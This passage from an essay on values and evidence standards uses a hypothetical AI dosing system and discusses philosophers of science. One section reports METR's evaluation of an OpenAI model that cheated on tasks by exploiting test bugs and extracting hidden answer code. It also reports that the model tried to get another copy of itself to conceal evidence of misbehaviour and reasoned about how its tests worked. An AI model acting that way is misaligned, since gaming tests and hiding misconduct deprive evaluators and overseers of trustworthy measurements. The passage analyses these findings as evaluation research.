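Suppose the dosing system makes 12 dangerous errors in 299 independent and representative trials. If its true error rate were 1%, the chance of at least that many errors would be less than one in 10,000. Patients may badly need the system, and the developer may go bankrupt without it, but neither is a reason to conclude that the rate is below 1%. If the system instead made no errors in 200 trials, the result would be less clear, and the stakes may then decide whether it is good enough for release.

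According to Varghese (2022), in *Epistemic Priority or Aims of Research?*, Daniel Steel defends a related rule that moral, political and commercial values may influence a scientific conclusion only if they do not obstruct the search for truth. These values therefore mostly break ties between methods or conclusions that are equally good on epistemic grounds. Steel also divides epistemic values into those that every true claim must have, such as internal consistency, and those that help people find the truth only in certain circumstances, such as simplicity.

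Douglas's rule requires people to check whether a value served as a reason for the conclusion, while Steel's requires them to check whether it led the inquiry away from the truth. If two test methods were equally accurate, Steel would let the hospital choose the one that is less likely to miss a dangerous error. In *Environmental Justice, Values, and Scientific Expertise*, Steel and Whyte (2012) compared the two approaches in a case of disputed research on environmental justice and preferred Steel's.

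Varghese objects that truth is not the only aim of science that informs regulation. Regulators also need results in time to protect people, and may reasonably prefer a quick test to a slower, more accurate one. This is a good objection if Steel's rule requires the most accurate method regardless of delay. But it does not show that values should override evidence, because a regulator can choose the quick test when people are in danger and still report honestly how often it is wrong.

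### What the stakes determine in a test

The number of trials a developer needs depends on both kinds of judgement. Suppose the trials are independent and the prescriptions resemble those the system will handle after release. If the system fails in a share *p* of uses, the chance that it passes *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a system whose failure rate is exactly at the risk threshold, this chance should be no more than 1 minus the required confidence. The developer therefore needs

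*n* ≥ ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − threshold).

This formula produced the earlier table, including the 299 trials needed at 95% confidence and the 459 needed at 99% for a threshold of 1%. For a threshold of 0.01%, it gives 29,956 trials at 95% confidence. Making the threshold a hundred times stricter requires about a hundred times as many trials, while raising the confidence from 95% to 99% requires only about 50% more.

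A stricter evidence standard also keeps more good systems out of use. The table compares a system that makes a dangerous error once in 100 uses with one that does so once in 1,000.

| Failure-free trials needed | Confidence that the rate is below 1% | Chance that the worse system passes | Chance that the better system fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 161 | 80% | 20% | 15% |
| 299 | 95% | 5% | 26% |
| 459 | 99% | 1% | 37% |

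Moving from 161 trials to 459 protects patients from the worse system, but more than doubles the chance that the developer of the better one will have to gather more evidence. That delay also harms patients, who wait longer for a useful check on their prescriptions. The hospital can't choose between the rows by mathematics alone, because the choice depends on how bad each mistake would be. A break-even calculation like the one described earlier is one way to compare them.

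The stakes do not determine how many errors the system made, whether the trials were independent or whether the test prescriptions were representative. It is harder to say whether the stakes may affect how assessors classify unclear cases. If a borderline dose counts as an error and there are no others, the developer needs 473 trials instead of 299 at the same threshold and confidence. Douglas's view would allow the assessors to count it as an error because patients could die. But they should apply the same rule to every borderline dose, including those in trials whose result they dislike, and report that they did.

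### When the tests are unrepresentative

The formula fails if the trials leave out something that matters in use. Suppose one in ten of next year's prescriptions will be for a new drug that is not in the old records, and the system makes a dangerous error on 20% of those prescriptions. Its overall error rate is then at least 2%. It could still pass 30,000 trials on old prescriptions, and the developer would seem to have overwhelming evidence that its error rate is below 0.01%.

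Raising the confidence level does not help, because the extra trials would come from the same records. Even 29 trials on the new drug without a failure would be more useful. They would support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the system fails on less than 10% of those prescriptions, which would mean the new drug adds less than one percentage point to the overall failure rate.

High stakes are a good reason to look for such omissions and test for them. But a developer cannot learn from the stakes what the omissions are, or make up for a poor sample by promising to be 99% sure. The sample may also become unrepresentative after release. Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025) warn in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* that changes in a system's surroundings can invalidate an earlier assessment, so its operators have to keep monitoring it.

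### What another test is worth

The stakes also help determine whether to test further. Decision analysts calculate the value of information from a test as how much they expect the results to improve their decision. This value is zero if no possible result would change the decision, however uncertain the analysts are.

Di Francesco and colleagues calculated the value of further testing for a neural network that detects weld defects in X-ray images. The network correctly identified all 60 test images of one serious defect, in which weld metal was missing. Sixty successes still leave some chance that it will miss such a defect, and a failed weld can be very expensive. They estimated that each defective weld would cost about £4,502 on average if the network worked alone and £3,350 if a human inspector checked it, on the generous assumption that inspectors never make mistakes. Using the inspector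 was therefore better, but further tests might show that the network was reliable enough to work alone. For a project with 100 images of this defect, they valued further testing at no more than £5,107. For images of sound welds, they expected no benefit from further testing, because learning more about the network's reliability was unlikely to change which method was best.

The same calculation can give different answers for different stakeholders. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the dosing system's trials were representative and its error rate is 0.1%, and a 20% chance that they missed a problem and the rate is 3%. If each correct use brings a benefit of 1 and each error a loss of 99, releasing now gains an average of 0.9 per use in the first case and loses an average of 2 in the second, which gives an expected gain of 0.32 per use. If the hospital could find out which case was true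 and release only a sound system, the expected gain would rise to 0.72. It should therefore be willing to give up as much as 0.40 per use to find out, or 4,000 over 10,000 prescriptions.

The developer described earlier bears only 9 of the 99 lost with each error. It gains 0.99 per use if the error rate is 0.1% and 0.70 if the rate is 3%. Because it would release the system either way, the extra test is worth nothing by its own calculation. It can reach this conclusion without wishful thinking, by leaving out most of the patients' losses.

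### Can anyone tell the two roles apart?

In *Direct and Indirect Roles for Values in Science*, Elliott (2011) finds the distinction between direct and indirect roles ambiguous. Hempel logically distinguished supporting a hypothesis from setting the rule for accepting it. Other philosophers use a distinction like Levi's between believing and acting, and allow values to influence only actions. Douglas mainly distinguishes between kinds of consequences, and Elliott argues that she does so in more than one way.

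She sometimes contrasts the direct consequences of a choice with the consequences of error. But suppose scientists wrongly declare a pesticide safe, regulators allow it, and more people get cancer. The cancers result from an error, yet they also seem to follow quite directly from what the scientists said. At other times she contrasts intended consequences with those of error, which doesn't cover the unforeseen effects of a true claim. Elliott thinks she could solve these problems by calling a role indirect when it concerns the consequences of error and direct otherwise.

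Even then, it is unclear why only the consequences of error should count. As Elliott explains, Douglas relies on the idea that scientists must not cause harm through recklessness or negligence. Someone who thinks scientists should bring about the best results overall would also count the benefits of being right, and so would not need the distinction.

If a developer wants the revenue from a safe system, that revenue is an intended benefit, and the developer's interest in it would play a direct role in accepting the claim that the system is safe. If the developer instead objects that withholding a safe system would cost it the same revenue, the loss is a consequence of error and may play an indirect role. Douglas's distinction therefore cannot keep revenue out of the evidence standard, and her dioxin example explicitly includes the cost of needless regulation to industry.

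Elliott accepts that the distinction may be useful as an ideal, but doubts that it can police what scientists do. Scientists accused of treating a value as evidence can answer that they merely use a different rule for accepting hypotheses. They may sincerely believe this, because people often cannot tell how they reached a conclusion. An engineer who hopes for a launch may think she has relaxed her standard of evidence when she has actually begun to interpret each result more favourably. Elliott notes that the difference is easier to tell when scientists use an explicit statistical rule.

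### Lowering the standard after seeing the results

Suppose the developer announces that it will release the dosing system only if it completes 299 trials without an error. It makes one error. The developer then says that patients are dying from human dosing errors, that delay does harm too, and that one error in 299 is acceptable. Each claim may be true, and if values may play an indirect role, the developer may base a standard on these claims.

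But the developer knew before the trials that patients were dying. If those deaths justified a looser standard, the developer could have chosen one then. The only new fact is the error, which is evidence against the system, so the developer has loosened its standard when the evidence got worse.

The change also makes the original confidence level misleading. If the developer would also accept one error, a system with an error rate of 1% has about a 20% chance of release instead of 5%, so the developer's real standard was 80% confidence. If it would accept two errors, the chance rises to about 42%. A developer that would excuse any number of errors will release the system whatever the trials show, so its values determine the conclusion even though it never cites them as evidence.

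Sometimes a later change to the standard is justified. If a hospital's dosing pharmacists all fell ill during the trials, delay would have become more harmful, and the hospital could reasonably accept weaker evidence. To tell such a case from an excuse, an outsider can ask whether the new reason would have led to the same change if the system had passed. The developer should also keep the original result in its report, state the new confidence level and explain what changed.

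### What the rule forbids and allows

If evidence has priority, the developer may not treat expected revenue as a sign that the system is safe, or dismiss a clear error because it would delay the launch. It also may not report 95% confidence when it would have accepted an 80% standard. The hospital may not exaggerate the error rate to discourage a careless ward from using the system, even if this would save lives. Each of these acts would give other people a false account of the trial evidence.

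The rule allows the hospital to require 99% confidence on a children's ward and 80% in an emergency, if it says so. It also allows a developer to argue for a loose standard because delay costs money. The distinction between standards and evidence doesn't determine whether, or how much, that money should count against a patient's life.

The rule also does little about evidence that people never collect. A developer that avoids testing its system on the new drug has no bad results to explain, and its 30,000 clean trials are genuine. If someone objects only because many patients will depend on the drug, the developer can answer that values must not override the evidence. Brown rejects the priority of evidence partly because evidence can be unrepresentative without anyone yet knowing why.

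## The view that values may also call the evidence into question

Suppose the dosing system has passed 30,000 trials on old prescriptions, and a hospital's chief pharmacist still does not trust it. She cannot point to a fault in the trials. If evidence always takes priority over values when the two conflict, her concern for patients may lead her to demand stricter proof, but once the trials meet that demand she has to accept the results. Brown thinks people in her position may sometimes reject the evidence.

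### Faults that nobody has found yet

In Brown's view, people who give priority to evidence trust it too readily. Evidence can be noisy, unrepresentative or irrelevant to the question, and researchers may take a long time to find out what is wrong with it.

His examples come from astronomy. Opponents of Copernicus argued that if the Earth turned, a stone dropped from a tower would land to the west of it, because the tower would move east while the stone fell. The stone lands at the foot of the tower, and until Galileo worked out that it shares the Earth's motion, nobody could see why this was not evidence against Copernicus. Opponents also argued that if the Earth went round the Sun, the nearer stars should seem to shift over the year. They do, but the shift was far too small for the instruments of the time to detect. Astronomers took even longer to deal with this objection, but Brown (2012)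 notes in *The source and status of values for socially responsible science* that it did not halt the Copernican revolution. Astronomers had other good reasons to believe the theory, so they could reasonably suspect the evidence before they knew what was wrong with it.

Hindsight makes these examples look stronger than they are, since many people have dismissed evidence against a favourite theory and turned out to be wrong. Also, the Copernicans' reasons were about the heavens, whereas the pharmacist's concern for patients is not a theory of how the dosing system works. To extend the argument to her, Brown needs to show that a value judgement can also be a good reason to doubt the evidence.

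### Testing a value judgement

Brown distinguishes value judgements from preferences. A doctor who simply likes working fast has a preference. If she concludes on reflection that speed is worth more to her patients than a second check of each prescription, she has made a value judgement, and she can have better or worse reasons for it. Brown cites the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who says a value judgement is roughly the hypothesis "try it, you'll like it". The doctor can test hers by dropping the second check, and if she regrets it, she has learned something about her values.

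Brown concludes that evidence should not automatically defeat a judgement that people have reasoned about and tested. In *Weaving Value Judgment into the Tapestry of Science* (2018), he adds that giving priority to evidence makes sense only if values have no standing as knowledge, or less than evidence has. *Science and Values, Once Again* (2021) questions whether moral and social values can have such standing, although it accepts that people can resolve conflicts between values rationally.

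Even if they can, someone who gives priority to evidence has a good reply. Suppose the doctor regrets dropping the second check because three patients nearly received fatal doses. Those near misses are facts about how dosing goes wrong, and they may well be a reason to distrust 30,000 clean trials. But they are themselves evidence, so a person who puts evidence first can take them into account. Without them, her value judgement is only that fatal doses are terrible, which does not help to show whether the trials were sound.

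Brown could answer that people can rarely separate the two so neatly. The chief pharmacist's unease may come from thirty years of cases that she could not list. Her unease would then be a good reason to investigate, but only because of those cases. The same unease would deserve much less attention if it came from a colleague who simply disliked computers.

### Satisfying both standards

Brown bases his alternative on the work of the philosopher Janet Kourany. In her view, good research has to meet both evidential and ethical standards, and neither overrides the other. Well-meant research with poor evidence fails, and so does well-supported research that is racist or sexist. Brown points out that requiring both makes the requirements for research stricter.

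Evidence and values may still conflict. Kourany considers what would happen if a racist or sexist stereotype were true. If scientists rejected it on principle, their theories would keep failing, and she expects that they would eventually give up that line of research. She compares their research to what the philosopher Imre Lakatos called a research programme, in which scientists protect a core assumption and adjust everything else to fit. Lakatos tried to describe when it becomes rational to abandon such a programme.

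Brown objects that this sets no deadline for giving up a view. Paul Feyerabend had already pointed out that, on Lakatos's account, it never becomes irrational to carry on with a research programme, so dogmatic researchers can put off changing their minds forever. A developer could likewise treat its system's safety as the core assumption and blame every bad result on the test equipment.

Brown therefore adds that both evidence and values must be open to revision, so that people may re-examine either when they conflict. He admits that this does not prevent wishful thinking by itself, and suggests a further restriction such as "minimal mutilation", changing as little as possible of what one already accepts. In the version he prefers, evidence, theory and values play different roles and must together solve the problem that prompted the inquiry. Brown concludes that people may reject evidence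 that fits badly with a favoured hypothesis and compelling value judgements, but only if they can still solve that problem.

He follows Anderson in holding that the danger is dogmatism rather than values. Someone whose mind no result could change has settled the conclusion in advance, and it matters little whether she clings to a moral conviction or to old data. He also thinks the priority of evidence encourages dogmatism about values, because people who regard values as mere preferences see no point in examining them.

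### How values enter the description of evidence

Magnus (2018), in *Science, Values, and the Priority of Evidence*, questions whether researchers ever have evidence that is free of values in the first place. His main example is Ray Davis's attempt in the 1960s to detect neutrinos, particles that nuclear reactions in the Sun produce. Davis placed a large tank of a chlorine compound in an abandoned mine. Neutrinos turned a few of the chlorine atoms into radioactive argon, which he extracted and measured. He could have described what he observed in several ways, from the safest to the boldest:

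- marks on the output of an instrument
- argon atoms in the tank
- neutrinos reaching the Earth
- neutrinos leaving the Sun
- the rate of certain reactions inside the Sun.

The bolder descriptions give physicists more information but can be wrong in more ways. Davis found far fewer neutrinos than physicists had predicted, and they took decades to establish why. They now think neutrinos change from one kind to another on their way to Earth. His measurements were a good guide to how many neutrinos of one kind reached Earth, but not to how many had left the Sun.

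Magnus argues that no purely scientific rule could have determined which description Davis should choose. Davis had to weigh how bad it would be to make a false claim against how bad it would be to miss an important truth, and Magnus counts that as a value judgement, even in research with no practical use. The evidence alone does not favour any of the descriptions, so it makes no sense to say that evidence should take priority over values here.

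The assessors of the dosing system face a similar choice. They could report that two pharmacists accepted all 200 approvals, that all 200 doses were safe, or that the system is safe on prescriptions of this kind. A hospital would learn most from the last statement, but it is also the most likely to be false.

This argument is less useful for dismissing a result than it may seem. Davis could have made a weaker claim, about argon atoms instead of neutrinos, but he would still have had to report how many atoms he found. Magnus also limits which consequences count. A young scientist may benefit if the claims in her published paper are true, but that gives her no reason to believe them. The relevant consequences are what she would gain by believing a claim if it were true and what she would lose by believing it if it were false. Douglas would accept the same limit, because she allows values an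 indirect role.

### Ethical arguments about definitions

Lewens (2025), in *Towards a Direct Role for Values in the Heart of Science*, goes further and defends a direct role for some ethical arguments. He denies that all such arguments are wishful thinking and holds that they can be good or bad, much like scientific ones. For example, someone who defends the use of rats in a vaccine study can cite the people it may save and how little the rats will suffer. The cuteness of rats and the researchers' need for something to do are irrelevant.

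Can values support a scientific claim? Lewens starts from what the philosopher Anna Alexandrova calls mixed hypotheses, which contain at least one term whose definition presupposes a value judgement. During the COVID-19 pandemic, England's public health agency at first counted every death after a positive test as a COVID-19 death, however long after the test it occurred. One of its directors said that the agency chose this method to avoid underestimating deaths early in the pandemic. It later limited its daily figures to deaths within 28 days of a positive test. The agency relied partly on values to choose each definition, but anyone could then count the deaths without making further value judgements.

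Douglas could accept this example, since the values influenced the choice of definition before the counting began. Lewens replies that choosing a definition is sometimes the scientific task itself. In 2012, Richard Frankham and other biologists asked which definition of a species conservationists should use. Under one definition, an isolated group of animals counts as a separate species once biologists can reliably tell it apart from others. Small groups often become distinguishable by chance. Conservationists who treated them as separate species would be reluctant to let them breed with their neighbours, and inbreeding could then wipe them out. The biologists preferred a definition based on which animals can breed successfully with each other. Their argument appealed partly to the good of conservation, and Lewens does not consider this wishful thinking.

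He does not claim that values bear on every hypothesis. If a stretch of coast may collapse, the hardship of moving people needlessly has no bearing on how likely the collapse is. He leaves open whether values could ever support a claim that is not mixed. His argument would let a hospital reason ethically about whether a slightly excessive dose should count as a dangerous error, but it gives the hospital no reason to doubt the count once everyone has agreed on what to count.

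### One AI model, three measurements

METR (2026), a non-profit research group, faced such a choice when it tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an AI model made by the US company OpenAI. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can run.

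The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Closest question |
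|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | What can the model do within the rules? |
| Discard the attempt | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | What can it do on the attempts where it does not cheat? |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the test's reliable range | On which tasks can it get a passing score by any means? |

METR usually uses the first rule, but it did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. The confidence intervals do not account for the choice of rule. The first interval, 5 to 40 hours, contains neither of the other two estimates.

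Much of this choice can be settled by stating clearly what the evaluation is meant to find out. A company that wants to know how much programming it can delegate to the model should count cheating as failure, because it does not want stolen answers. Someone who fears that the model could do dangerous research needs to be more careful, because the model may have cheated on tasks it could have solved honestly, and counting those attempts as failures would hide some of its ability. Counting every cheat as a success can overstate that ability, since real research problems have no hidden answer to steal. Discarding the attempts avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

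Values matter more in deciding which question to ask. A release decision may depend on what the model can do if it ignores the rules, and the people a mistake would harm have good reason to want to know. Values may also affect how testers classify unclear cases, such as a clever shortcut that the instructions did not quite forbid. METR notes that the wording of the instructions can influence how often a model cheats.

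By contrast, nobody needs values to see that the measurement of GPT-5.6 was unreliable. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the measurement to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds when you are barefoot and over 3,000 when you wear boots. Anyone would question the scale, whatever weight they were hoping for. The case supports Brown's claim that evidence can be bad, but it does not show that values should decide when to reject it.

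METR still had to reach a conclusion, so it relied on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. It judged that the model was not significantly ahead of the best existing ones at software and research tasks, and did not believe that it would enable fully automated AI research. Douglas would say that how much indirect evidence is enough for that judgement depends on how bad an error would be.

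### The developer's version of the argument

If values can justify rejecting evidence, a developer may use them to dismiss an unwelcome result. Imagine an evaluator who distrusts a reassuring test result for the dosing system because an error could kill patients, and a developer who distrusts an alarming one because delay is costly. Neither has found a fault in the test behind the result. Most people would sympathise more with the evaluator, but Brown's conditions have to explain why.

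Brown's distinction between preferences and value judgements rules out the crudest version of the developer's argument. He insists that people may want something that is not worth wanting, and that even agreement among stakeholders does not make it valuable, so wanting revenue is not enough. But the developer can instead argue that patients will die of human dosing errors while they wait for the system, which is a serious moral reason. Brown says philosophers still need an account of how to tell good value judgements from bad ones, and in 2018 he only sketched what it should contain.

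The requirement to stay open to revision does not distinguish the two either, because both can promise to change their minds. That promise means little unless they say in advance what result would change them. "Minimal mutilation" may even favour the developer, because if a company already believes that its system is safe, rejecting one unfavourable test result disturbs its beliefs less than accepting it would.

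Brown's most useful condition is that people who reject evidence must still be able to solve the problem they started with. If the developer's problem is how to launch by spring, rejecting an alarming test solves it. Someone else therefore has to make the developer address whether the system endangers patients. A developer who rejects an alarming test has not answered that question, and neither has an evaluator who rejects a reassuring one, so both need better evidence. If the developer carries the burden of proof, it gains little by rejecting the alarming test, because it still has to show that the system is safe.

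The evaluator can abuse the condition too, by demanding another test after every clean result. METR comes close to a position that no result could overturn. It found the model's open misbehaviour partly reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed and reported it, and so would probably notice something worse. But if future models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because the models might have learned to avoid detection.

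But METR gives specific grounds for this worry. The incidents that OpenAI reported included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour, and in METR's own tests the model reasoned about how the tests worked. METR also says that outsiders would need deep access to the company's internal systems to check. A developer that doubts an alarming result can likewise name the suspected fault, show some sign of it and say what would settle the matter. Someone who gives priority to evidence could accept this, because neither METR nor the developer would be using values to decide whether the test was faulty.

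Developers may also have simpler ways to handle unfavorable findings. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information.

### Would we have questioned the opposite result?

A more practical check is to ask whether the doubter would have questioned the opposite result. If the developer would have accepted a clean result without looking for faults in the test, its doubts about the alarming one probably have more to do with the result than with the test. The evaluator may fail this check too, since she might have accepted an alarming result at once.

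One-sided checking distorts the result even when every correction is right. Suppose the dosing system makes 12 dangerous errors in 1,000 trials. The scorers miss 4 of these errors and wrongly mark 8 harmless approvals as dangerous, so their first count is 16. The table shows what happens if someone then rechecks some of the trials without making mistakes.

| Trials rechecked | Dangerous errors counted | Error rate |
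|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 1.6% |
| Only those marked dangerous | 8 | 0.8% |
| Only those marked safe | 20 | 2.0% |
| All | 12 | 1.2% |

A developer that rechecks only the bad results can honestly defend each correction and still bring the measured rate below a threshold of 1%, even though the true rate in these trials is higher. An evaluator who rechecks only the good results overstates the rate by 0.8 percentage points, twice as much as the developer understates it. Asking how each would have treated the opposite result exposes both biases more directly than any of Brown's conditions does.

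However, the developer's mistake, though smaller, is more serious for someone deciding whether to release the system. A safety case needs an upper limit on the number of errors. The evaluator has found every error that the scorers missed, so she can truthfully set that limit at 20. The developer can only say that there were at least 8, which is no evidence that the system is safe. The evaluator may therefore have good reason to check the clean results first, especially if a missed error is much worse than a needless delay. She would mislead people only if she presented 2.0% as her best estimate.

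The test also has a weakness, because it depends on what people would have done. An engineer may believe that she would have checked a clean result just as carefully, and nobody can prove her wrong. A developer can avoid the problem by deciding before the trials which results it will recheck, and then rechecking the same share of passes and failures.

Even a developer that does this has to decide how heavily to weigh a missed danger against a needless delay, and whose losses to count. Hicks (2014) found that Douglas's distinction could not adequately explain the difference between legitimate and illegitimate influences of values in two cases, and turned to ethics for an answer.

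## Whose interests may set the standard

One of those cases was a trial in which the US drug company Merck compared its painkiller Vioxx with another, naproxen. As Hicks recounts in *A New Direction for Science and Values*, eight patients on Vioxx had heart attacks or sudden cardiac deaths, compared with one on naproxen. The published article reported only five heart attacks on Vioxx. Two Merck scientists had exchanged emails about one of the deaths left out of the article. One thought a heart attack was the likely cause but was willing to call the cause unknown, and the other thought it would be best to do so. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004 because of evidence that it caused heart attacks.

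Hicks points out that Merck could have defended its conduct under Douglas's rule by saying that profit affected only its standard of evidence. The company demanded very strong proof of danger and very weak proof of benefit, because scrapping the drug would waste millions of dollars and years of work. Hicks still thinks profit's influence was plainly wrong. So there must be some limit on whose interests may set the standard, as well as on how they may do so.

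In *The new demarcation problem*, Holman and Wilholt (2022) named the search for such limits after the demarcation problem, philosophers of science's earlier search for a criterion that separates science from pseudoscience. Holman and Wilholt believe that specialists now agree that values play a necessary part in the core of science (Uygun Tunç and Tunç, for example, do not). The new problem is to separate the legitimate influences of values from the illegitimate ones. The paper sets out what a good solution would have to achieve but does not claim to provide one.

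The question is difficult partly because people worry about several things at once. *Concerns about Contextual Values in Science and the Legitimate/Illegitimate Distinction* (de Melo-Martín, 2024) separates the worry about distorted findings from the worry about imposed values, both of which also lie behind the value-free ideal. Good intentions do not prevent either problem. Assessors who care only about patients may still exaggerate an error rate, or apply a 99% standard without telling the hospital, which wanted 80%.

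### Judging the interest on its merits

Hicks starts from the purpose of an activity. People make medicines to protect health, which is worth having for its own sake, while profit is worth having only for what it can buy. The profit motive is just how a market economy gets companies to make medicines. A drug company that sacrifices patients' health for profit therefore fails by the standards of its own industry, and we can see this without reconstructing its scientists' reasoning. Likewise, the developer of the dosing system may want revenue to pay for its work, but may not accept more harm to patients to increase that revenue.

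This approach can treat different interests differently, which neither Douglas's rule nor Steel's does. Hicks suspects that most people would immediately refuse to trade accuracy for profit but would hesitate to refuse if the trade were for patients' health. But this gives companies an easy defence. Merck could have said that it resolved doubtful cases in the drug's favour so that patients would get a useful painkiller sooner. Answering that defence requires knowing whether patients would have been better off, which the trial was supposed to help settle.

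Hicks also derives his standards from the commitments of people in a particular activity, not from principles that bind everyone. He acknowledges that some readers will find this too relativistic. An executive might insist that the drug industry exists to make money. Hicks replies that something valuable only as a means cannot be the purpose of an activity, but he offers this only as a plausible assumption. De Melo-Martín would add that a dispute over which values are objectionable is an ordinary ethical disagreement, and that calling one side illegitimate does not resolve it.

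### Asking the people affected

The philosophers Kristen Intemann, Andrew Schroeder and Greg Lusk look to democratic procedures instead. De Melo-Martín explains that they want the people affected by research to help choose the values that guide it. Scientists lack the moral authority to choose alone, as MacGillivray also argued, and a growing number of them have commercial interests. This argument is especially strong for a release decision. Patients who arrive at a hospital at night cannot choose whether software will check their prescriptions, so they can influence its standard of safety only beforehand.

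Winsberg (2024), in *Managing Values in Science*, doubts that the public could pass its values to scientists in a usable form. He imagines someone asking an expert on trucks whether there is time to cross the road. To answer yes or no, the expert must estimate when the truck will arrive and weigh the benefit of crossing against the harm of being hit, and may be unable to say how much each contributed to the answer. There are also too many outcomes to list. A faulty belt buckle may embarrass a lecturer or kill a mountaineer, and a public that wanted to set the standard for buckles would have to assign a numerical value to each outcome. Similarly, the assessors of the dosing system cannot tell from "patients come first" whether a slight overdose is a tenth or a thousandth as bad as a fatal one.

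Winsberg and Stephanie Harvard suggest that stakeholders should take part in the methodological decisions. For example, a few patients could join the pharmacists who classify borderline doses. These patients would understand the choices much better than voters could, but would be less representative.

A majority can also be wrong. Winsberg credits Schroeder with recognising that the values a public endorses may differ from the ethically best ones. *Managing Values in Science: From Democratic Alignment to Systematic Value Pluralism* (2026) is a Virginia Tech paper that shares its main title with Winsberg's. It raises the further objection that scientists who systematically aligned their judgements with the public's current values would be less able to help the public revise and improve those values. The paper argues that pluralism would preserve this critical role and still earn public trust.

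Winsberg describes a related proposal by Stephen John. Policymakers would let several groups of scientists work from different values and learn what the world looks like from each perspective. One team might count every dose above the recommended maximum as an error, while another might count only doses that could kill. This pluralism is better for finding out what is at stake than for making the decision. If three teams recommended 161, 299 and 459 clean trials of the dosing system, the developer would no doubt cite the lowest number, and the hospital would still have to choose.

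### Conventions and disclosure

Torsten Wilholt proposed a less ambitious test in 2009. Researchers who rely on each other's results cannot find out how much risk of error each colleague was willing to take, so they need shared conventions. A researcher who departs from them without saying so misleads the others, even if every number is correct.

De Melo-Martín summarises his main example, industry studies of bisphenol A, a chemical that mimics the hormone oestrogen. Some researchers used a strain of rat that is particularly insensitive to oestrogen. To check that the experiment could detect oestrogen-like effects, they gave some of the rats DES, a drug known to act like oestrogen. These rats showed no effect either, so the researchers should have realised that the strain was unsuitable. They left this check out of their publications, and readers concluded that bisphenol A was safer than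 the evidence warranted.

Wilholt's test is easy to apply in such cases, because nobody has to judge whether the researchers' interests were worthy. It also prevents a company from loosening its standard after a disappointing result. But a binding convention can still be a bad one. The people who chose it may have weighed the two errors badly or had a different product in mind. A new kind of product may have no convention at all.

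Disclosure needs even less agreement. Kevin Elliott and Daniel McKaughan argue that scientists should give people enough information to see how value judgements affected the results and whether their own values would lead them to the same conclusion. If the assessors of the dosing system say they counted the borderline dose as an error, a hospital that disagrees can reclassify it, which raises the probability that the error rate is below 1% from 60% to 87%. Winsberg objects that scientists often do not know which values shaped their choices, so they cannot fully disclose those values.

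When one party makes a decision and another bears the harm, even complete disclosure does not give the second party a say. A developer could count only its own losses when deciding to release a system, and even if it disclosed this and showed its calculation, patients could not change the decision.

### What a decider's own stake leaves out

Under the break-even rule, a developer that bears only part of the harm can tolerate a higher error rate and so needs fewer trials. If it bears a tenth of each loss and keeps the whole benefit, its limit rises from 1% to about 9%. It then needs only 32 error-free trials, instead of 299, to be 95% confident that the error rate is below its limit.

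| Share of each loss the developer bears | Its break-even error rate | Clean trials needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.0% | 299 |
| Half | 2.0% | 150 |
| A tenth | 9.2% | 32 |
| A hundredth | 50.3% | 5 |

The developer can run these trials honestly and report the right confidence level. But a system with an error rate of 5% would have about a 19% chance of passing 32 trials. After release, the developer would gain 0.46 per use on average, and patients would lose 4.46.

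Everyone's stake is partial. An investor may ignore the patients, and a patient who gets no benefit from the system may want no risk at all. Others can challenge these views, and whoever decides can weigh them against each other. But when the decider also has a stake, that stake shapes the standard with nothing to offset it. This is a reason for suspicion when the developer decides, even if its interest is respectable.

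Public officials can have the opposite problem. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an opinion piece from a US free-market organisation, argues that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) suffers more from approving a bad drug than from rejecting a good one. Newspapers can name the victims of a bad drug but not the people who die for lack of a good one, who are in what the piece calls an "invisible graveyard". If a regulator of the dosing system felt each loss in full but only a tenth of each benefit, it would set the limit at about 0.1% and demand 2,968 clean trials. Patients would then go without a useful system because of the regulator's interest in its own reputation.

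The developer's revenue is often already in the calculation, so adding it separately would count it twice. If a correct use is worth 1 to the hospital and its patients, and the hospital pays the developer 0.6 for it, the hospital and patients gain 0.4 and the developer gains 0.6, which still adds up to 1. A developer that added its revenue to the full health benefit would get 1.6. That would raise the break-even rate to 1.6% and cut the required number of clean trials from 299 to 187, so the developer's 200 trials would then be enough.

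The law could also make the developer pay for all the harm it causes, which would lower the developer's own break-even rate to 1%. This works only for losses the developer can afford, because a company that would go bankrupt after ten deaths has no further financial reason to prevent an eleventh.

### When waiting does the harm

The developer's best reply is that patients also lose out while it runs another 267 trials, and that those patients matter as much as the ones a bad system would harm.

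Sometimes this reply is good enough. Suppose the extra trials take a month, in which the hospital writes 30,000 prescriptions, and the system's error rate is either 0.1% or 5%. For everyone affected, using the system that month would bring a net benefit of 27,000 at the lower error rate and a net loss of 120,000 at the higher one. Using it is therefore worthwhile if the lower rate is more than about 82% likely. If the two rates were equally likely before testing, 32 error-free trials raise the probability of the lower one to 83%. The hospital should then start using the system while the trials continue, as long as it would withdraw the system immediately if they went badly.

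The margin is thin. If the system had only a 40% chance of being the good one before testing, 32 clean trials would raise that chance to 77%, and the hospital should still wait. The developer would have to defend its starting odds, its estimate of the harm from delay and the hospital's ability to withdraw the system. The developer's own break-even rate of 9% would be irrelevant, because if it appeals to what patients lose by waiting, it must also count what they lose from errors.

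### Error rates for medicines

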